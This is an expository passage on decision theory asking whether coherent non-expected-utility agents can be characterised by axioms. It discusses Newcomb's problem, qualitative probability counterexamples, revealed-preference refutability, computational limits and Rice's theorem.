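Newcomb's problem shows why the second question is separate. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, the closed box may contain £1 million and the other box contains £1,000. The agent values every pound equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². If it treats the contents as fixed, taking both boxes gives it £1,000 more in every state, whatever its risk function. If it supposes that the prediction would vary with its choice, the closed box alone scores 0.99² × £1,000,000 = £980,100 and both boxes score £1,000 + 0.01² × £1,000,000 = £1,100, so it takes only the closed box. A different risk function can change this second result, because an agent for which r(0.99) exceeds r(0.01) by less than 0.001 would take both boxes.

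The answers can also depend on one another. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities a man will visit and waits for him there. As soon as the man settles on one city, he has reason to prefer the other. The usual solution is to toss a coin that Death can't predict. When the cities differ in other ways, this solution requires the man to consider a mixture of two equally good options as good as either one. Expected utility and betweenness both guarantee this, but an investor with r(p) = p² can consider the mixture worse than both options.

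The post's main idea is that arguments for one axiom usually assume the rest of the standard package, so an agent that departs from the package in two ways can be safer than one that departs in only one. The post calls such combinations "islands of stability", with expected utility as the mainland. Examples include the resolute investor, the graduate who compares whole plans, and the worst-case bettor whose priors or updating keep it from changing its mind.

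It finds the same pattern in preferences about time. Someone may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow. After 30 days, they will want to switch to the £100. Discounting by the same proportion for each day of delay prevents the switch, and so does a binding commitment to the original choice.

The post also warns about false islands, which look different from expected utility but aren't, such as the geometric average over outcomes. A package that avoids one problem can still have another. For example, the resolute investor may still recommend a decision rule other than its own.

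This approach works better than a list of axioms for comparing the agents in the opening table, because it includes what each agent needs over time. But so far it is a catalogue of existing theories. The post marks many combinations as open, meaning that its author found neither a developed theory nor a proof that none could exist. Much of its technical appendix is AI-generated and unverified. The post also adds a fourth question to the three, about how the agent learns from what it observes, and says that agents whose ranking has gaps or depends on the menu may need further entries. It gives no axioms that a package must satisfy to be an island, and no proof that the islands it names are the only ones.

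## Whether the whole class could resist axioms

The catalogue of islands may be incomplete because nobody has yet found the principle that connects them. Or there may be no such principle, in which case coherent agents as a class would resist axioms. To tell which, we need to know what axioms would have to achieve. Success could mean any of four things:

- A formula: a representation theorem shows that the agents are exactly those that maximise a certain kind of score.
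- A finite list: a fixed number of conditions picks out the agents.
- Refutability: whenever an agent falls outside the class, some finite set of its choices proves it.
- A quick test: a computer can tell in reasonable time whether a given set of choices fits the class.

A class can have some of these and lack others, and several well-understood theories do.

### Ordinary probability has no finite list

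Suppose an agent ranks events by how likely it thinks they are, without giving numbers. Bruno de Finetti proposed that such a ranking should be complete and transitive, that any possible event should rank above an impossible one, and that adding the same outcome to two events should never change which is likelier. He conjectured that every ranking that meets these conditions fits some assignment of probabilities. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a counterexample over five states.

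Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, works through a five-state example. Think of the states as five horses, exactly one of which will win. The agent's ranking meets de Finetti's conditions and includes these judgements:

| Less likely winner | More likely winner |
|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 4 |
| 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 or 5 |
| 2 or 5 | 1, 3 or 4 |

Horses 1, 3 and 4 appear twice in each column, and horses 2 and 5 appear once, so any probabilities would give the two columns the same total. But each event on the left would also have to be less probable than the one beside it, which would make the left total smaller, so no probabilities fit. If the agent holds a £1 bet on each event on the left and pays a penny to swap each for the bet beside it, it spends fourpence and wins exactly what it would have won without swapping.

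Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, and later Dana Scott, repaired the theory by forbidding balanced lists of comparisons like this one, however long. This gives infinitely many conditions, and no finite set of them is enough for every number of states. For a fixed number of states only finitely many matter, but the lists to check get longer as the number of states grows. With four states or fewer, de Finetti's conditions suffice. Five states require lists of up to four different comparisons, and six states require up to five. Peter Fishburn conjectured that the maximum is always one less than the number of states. Conder and Slinko's *A Counterexample to Fishburn’s Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* disproves this with a ranking on seven states that passes the checks on all shorter lists but fails with a list of seven.

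Requiring the agent to avoid sure losses doesn't guarantee that its ranking fits a probability either. In the five-horse example, the agent loses only the pennies. With six states, some rankings that meet de Finetti's conditions let a bookmaker win for certain without charging a fee, and a computer search found 5,202 of them. But Slinko explains that a ranking that rules out such wins may still fit no probability exactly, because the closest probabilities can make two events equally likely when the agent ranks one above the other.

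Although probability has no finite list of axioms, nobody concludes that it can't be classified. It still has a formula, finite observations can refute it, and a computer can quickly check whether a set of comparisons fits some probabilities.

### Ten outcomes and the gaps between them

In *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, Scott and Suppes (1958) found a similar problem with utility. Suppose an agent ranks ten outcomes and also judges which gaps between them are bigger. We want to give each outcome a number so that the differences between the numbers match these judgements.

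Suppose an agent ranks ten outcomes from worst to best. The five worst have four gaps between neighbours, and so do the five best. The agent matches each gap in the lower group with an equal gap in the upper group, but judges the whole distance across the lower group to be smaller than the distance across the upper group. We can't assign numbers to the outcomes that fit all these judgements, because equal gaps must add up to equal distances. If we leave out any one outcome, we can find numbers for the other nine, so checking nine at a time would never reveal the problem.

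Scott and Suppes constructed arbitrarily large examples of the same kind, so no finite list of universal conditions describes these agents. A universal condition states what holds for any outcomes we pick, without requiring further outcomes to exist. An ordinary ranking is much easier to check, because we only need to look at three outcomes at a time. Suppes (2001) reports in *Axiomatic Theories* that no finite list of first-order conditions works, even if the conditions can require further outcomes to exist. He credits this result mainly to Per Lindström.

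For finite cases, an infinite list of axioms can define any class, with one axiom excluding each finite pattern of judgements that doesn't belong. This is so easy that it hardly counts as classification. There are as many such classes as there are real numbers, but far fewer computer programs, so for most classes no program could print the list.

The answer also depends on what the conditions may mention. Three short conditions describe the preferences of an agent that notices a difference in utility only when it exceeds one unit. But Roberts showed in 1969 that no finite list of universal conditions is enough if they may mention only which pairs of options the agent can't tell apart.

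### What finite observations can refute

Even ordinary preferences need an infinite list of axioms if we see only some of an agent's comparisons. An agent might prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A without having been asked to compare A with C or B with D. Forbidding shorter cycles would not rule this out, and the same problem arises with longer cycles, so we need an axiom for every length. A computer can still find a cycle quickly.

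*General revealed preference theory* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2017) explains why so many theories can be refuted in this way. A theory often says that something unobservable, such as a utility function, explains the agent's choices. We can't refute it by trying utility functions one at a time, because there are infinitely many. But the paper proves that if universal conditions describe the theory when they can refer to the unobservable part, then universal conditions on the choices alone describe it too. If a program can list the original conditions, a program can also list the new ones, so it can eventually detect any set of choices that contradicts the theory.

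The theorem has limits. An example is the theory that every man in an infinite population can be matched with exactly one woman. If we can't observe the matching, no conditions on who is a man and who is a woman capture this theory, because none can rule out that the two groups are both infinite but differ in size.

*The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2010), an earlier paper by the same economists, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, shows that every condition that finite observations can refute can be written as a statement that certain observations never occur together. The paper applies this result to agents made up of a fixed number of selves, each with its own ranking of the options, and a rule that combines the rankings. The rule treats all options alike and compares two options only by how the selves rank those two. Attempts to axiomatise theories of such agents had failed.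 Without writing the axioms out, Chambers and colleagues proved that each theory has refutable axioms. A long failure to find axioms is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

Two of the VNM axioms are themselves hard to refute. If we record only the preferences that an agent expresses, the record cannot refute completeness, because the agent may be able to rank a pair that we never saw it compare. To refute completeness, we need to observe that the agent has no preference, for instance by slightly improving one of the graduate's two careers. No finite record can refute continuity, as the example of the agent that puts survival first showed.

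### How long a test takes

Suppose a diner follows one of two rankings at each meal, her own taste or her doctor's advice, and we don't know which she used when. If we are given the two rankings, we can easily check that they explain her choices, but finding them is much harder. José Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester found in 2010 that explaining unrestricted choices with as few rankings as possible is computationally intractable. Thomas Demuynck showed soon afterwards that even deciding whether two rankings are enough is NP-complete, which means that the number of steps any known method takes can grow exponentially with the data.

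If we allow as many rankings as there are dishes, the test becomes trivial, because we can put each dish at the top of one ranking and explain any choices. The theory rules out some choices only if we allow fewer rankings, and then it becomes hard to test. But these results concern the worst cases, and a computer can still test a short record of choices.

### How the VNM theorem avoids these problems

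The agent with the five horses compares only 32 events. An agent that also ranks lotteries over bets can't make the same judgements without violating independence. Let L be a lottery that gives it one of the four bets on the left of the table, each with probability ¼, and let R do the same for the bets on the right. The agent prefers each bet on the right to the one beside it. If we replace the bets in L with those in R one at a time, independence requires the agent to prefer R to L. But L and R both give it a ½ chance of the prize if horse 1, 3 or 4 wins and a ¼ chance if horse 2 or 5 wins, so they are the same.

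The same argument works for a balanced list of any length, so independence replaces infinitely many conditions. It can do this because the agent has preferences over every mixture.

Utility differences can be handled in a similar way. Scott and Suppes give eight axioms for an agent that, among other things, has an outcome exactly halfway in utility between any two others. It then has infinitely many outcomes, and its utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

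A short list of axioms therefore depends on a rich set of options, including many that the agent will never face. One commenter on Salamon's essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* objects to this and prefers the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, in which an agent needs to rank only scenarios it considers possible. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* keeps the number of outcomes finite but has to assume that they are equally spaced in utility. Even the VNM list is short only because it assumes the real numbers. Its continuity axiom is a type of Archimedean condition, which requires that enough copies of a small quantity always exceed a large one. According to Suppes, no first-order list of axioms, finite or infinite, can express such a condition.

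The results about horses and utility gaps are therefore only analogies for coherent agents. Most of the agents in the earlier sections rank all lotteries, and in that setting a single axiom can replace an infinite list of axioms. A proof that axioms cannot classify coherent agents would also need a definition of coherence.

### Too many agents, or only one kind

If coherence means only avoiding sure losses in decision trees that the agent foresees, an agent that keeps its plans can use any scoring rule that ranks a dominating plan above the plan it dominates. Some of these rules are absurd. For example, an agent paid in whole pounds could score a gamble by adding up a value for each pound it might receive. The value would be the square of the chance of getting at least that much for odd-numbered pounds, and the square root of that chance for even-numbered pounds.

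| Even chance of | Score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| £0 or £1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| £1 or £2 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| £2 or £3 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| £3 or £4 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

A guaranteed sum has a score equal to its amount, so this agent is cautious in the first row, reckless in the second, and so on forever. No single risk function describes the agent, and it has no reason for this pattern. But it still belongs to the class, because making a gamble better always raises the gamble's score.

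Among agents with complete, transitive and continuous preferences, this class is easy to axiomatise. We only have to add that the agent prefers a plan to any plan it dominates, and Debreu's theorem then guarantees a scoring function. An agent that makes even one dominated choice is outside the class. The class is vast, and its axioms tell us very little about its members. If we also admit the graduate and the agent with cyclic preferences, we can say only that each agent carries out some undominated plan.

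If coherence instead means meeting all of Hammond's conditions, only expected utility maximisers qualify. The axioms are then informative, but they exclude all the agents this report is about.

An informative class of exceptions would need a condition between these two. One candidate is that an agent should never pay to avoid free information, but this adds too little, because an agent that compares whole policies already meets it in most cases. Another is that an agent's rule should recommend itself, but this is too strong, because it comes close to requiring independence.

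### Remembering one number

A more promising condition limits how much of the past may affect later choices. An agent that satisfies betweenness has straight indifference lines, and no available plan lies above the line through its best plan. If the best plan has score v, it is therefore also the best plan for an expected utility maximiser with the utility function u(x, v) for that line. An expected utility maximiser never wants to change plans. So if the agent keeps its plans, it only has to remember v about the branches that didn't occur, and maximise the expected value of u(x, v) from then on.

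The agent for which £1 million has a utility of 0.85 + 0.1v planned to take the risky investment if it was offered, but then switched to the safe one. That plan has a score of 0.1. If the agent remembers this score when the offer comes, it values getting £1 million for certain at 0.86 and the risky investment at 0.909, so it keeps to its plan.

The risk-weighted investor can't tell which weights to use from the score alone. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, £1 million and £5 million, a certain £1 million and a 71% chance of £5 million both score about 1. But for small changes to the certain £1 million, a £5 million prize is worth no more than £1 million, while for small changes to the 71% chance, it is worth twice as much. Alice and Bob have the same difficulty, because plans with the same product can divide the benefit between them differently.

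An informative condition therefore lies between the two extremes. Under it, what might have happened may affect a later choice only through the value of the whole plan. This condition admits agents that make Allais's choices and excludes some agents that most people would call strange. But the argument for the condition is that following it saves memory. An agent that can easily remember more has no obvious reason to follow it, and the couple has a reason to violate it.

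### Agents given as programs

Another way to look for coherent agents is to consider every computer program that makes choices and ask which are coherent. No general procedure can answer this, because Rice's theorem (1953) rules out such a procedure for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The proof considers a program that runs a calculation and starts choosing coherently only if the calculation finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether a program ever makes coherent choices could also tell whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that in every case, so the first procedure cannot exist either.

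Rice's theorem limits what we can learn by reading programs, but it doesn't show that coherent agents lack axioms. It applies equally to expected utility maximisers, a class that four axioms define exactly. We can state exactly what it takes to belong to a class and still have no general way to decide whether a program belongs. The theorem also leaves us able to prove that some particular programs are coherent, which is easy for one that calculates expected utilities from a table and picks the option with the largest.

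If a program always gives an answer, we can eventually find any sure loss by giving it one finite decision problem after another, but we can never confirm this way that none exists. Undecidability would threaten the axioms only if we couldn't find violations by searching. Chambers and colleagues describe a theory of this kind, which has universal axioms although it may be impossible to show that a set of choices contradicts it. Sure losses are different because each one occurs in some finite tree.

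Every agent that is a program also has a complete finite description, its code, but code is a poor substitute for axioms. Dekel and Lipman imagine a black box that perfectly predicts an agent's choices. Someone designing the best incentives for the agent would still have to try every possible scheme, because the box wouldn't reveal any structure that could narrow the search.

### What people expect to find

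Salamon expects there to be several mathematical models of a mind, each stable under its own simplifying assumptions. A mind that took one of these models as its ideal would get better at following it, at least for a while. She compares the models to eyes, sonar and a sense of smell, which serve some of the same purposes in different animals.

One commenter replying to Salamon expects "a clean, elegant replacement to VNM", mainly because the world usually turns out to have more order than people can imagine beforehand. For example, before Darwin, nobody could have explained what sort of theory would make sense of biology. Another commenter doubts that this applies to values, where several structures may be equally compelling.

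The two expectations are compatible if one theorem covers several models, as Fishburn's theory covers both expected utility and some cyclic preferences. But so far the theorems that cover the most agents have been the least informative, and no informative theorem covers both the graduate and the investor. This supports Salamon only slightly, because theories of multiple selves also had no known axioms until somebody proved which axioms characterise them.

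A contributor to another online discussion thinks people focus on expected utility because they lack good formal models of weaker goal-directed agents. This is too pessimistic for single choices, because there are representation theorems for incomplete preferences, risk-weighting and unknown odds. The claim is more accurate for agents that must also learn and plan.

Others see no need to replace the VNM axioms. One of Salamon's commenters thinks Dutch book arguments are reason enough to satisfy them, and that the real test is roughly whether anyone can exploit you. Someone who passes would, for example, refuse to pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back. But the contestant who keeps her plan would refuse those taxis too, even though she violates independence, so the test rules out a lot of foolish behaviour without singling out expected utility.

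### What a new example would have to show

A new example agent would have to meet the four conditions from the first section, including having a reason for its behaviour that it could endorse. For each known family, it would also have to make a set of choices that no member of that family would make. It shouldn't simply combine known departures, as an agent would if it put survival first and then weighted its money by risk. A new formula alone isn't enough, as the agent with odd and even pounds shows.

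Even a successful example would only add one more family. If there are finitely many families and each has a finite list of axioms, then a finite list can also classify the whole class, perhaps inelegantly, by requiring an agent to satisfy every axiom on at least one of the families' lists.

To prove that no finite list of universal conditions is enough, somebody would need to find, for every number n, an incoherent agent that looks coherent to anyone who checks only n options at a time, as in the example with ten outcomes. A single incoherent agent would be enough to prove that the class has no refutable axioms, if every finite set of its choices could also have come from a coherent agent. The agent that puts survival first would already be such a case if coherence required continuity.
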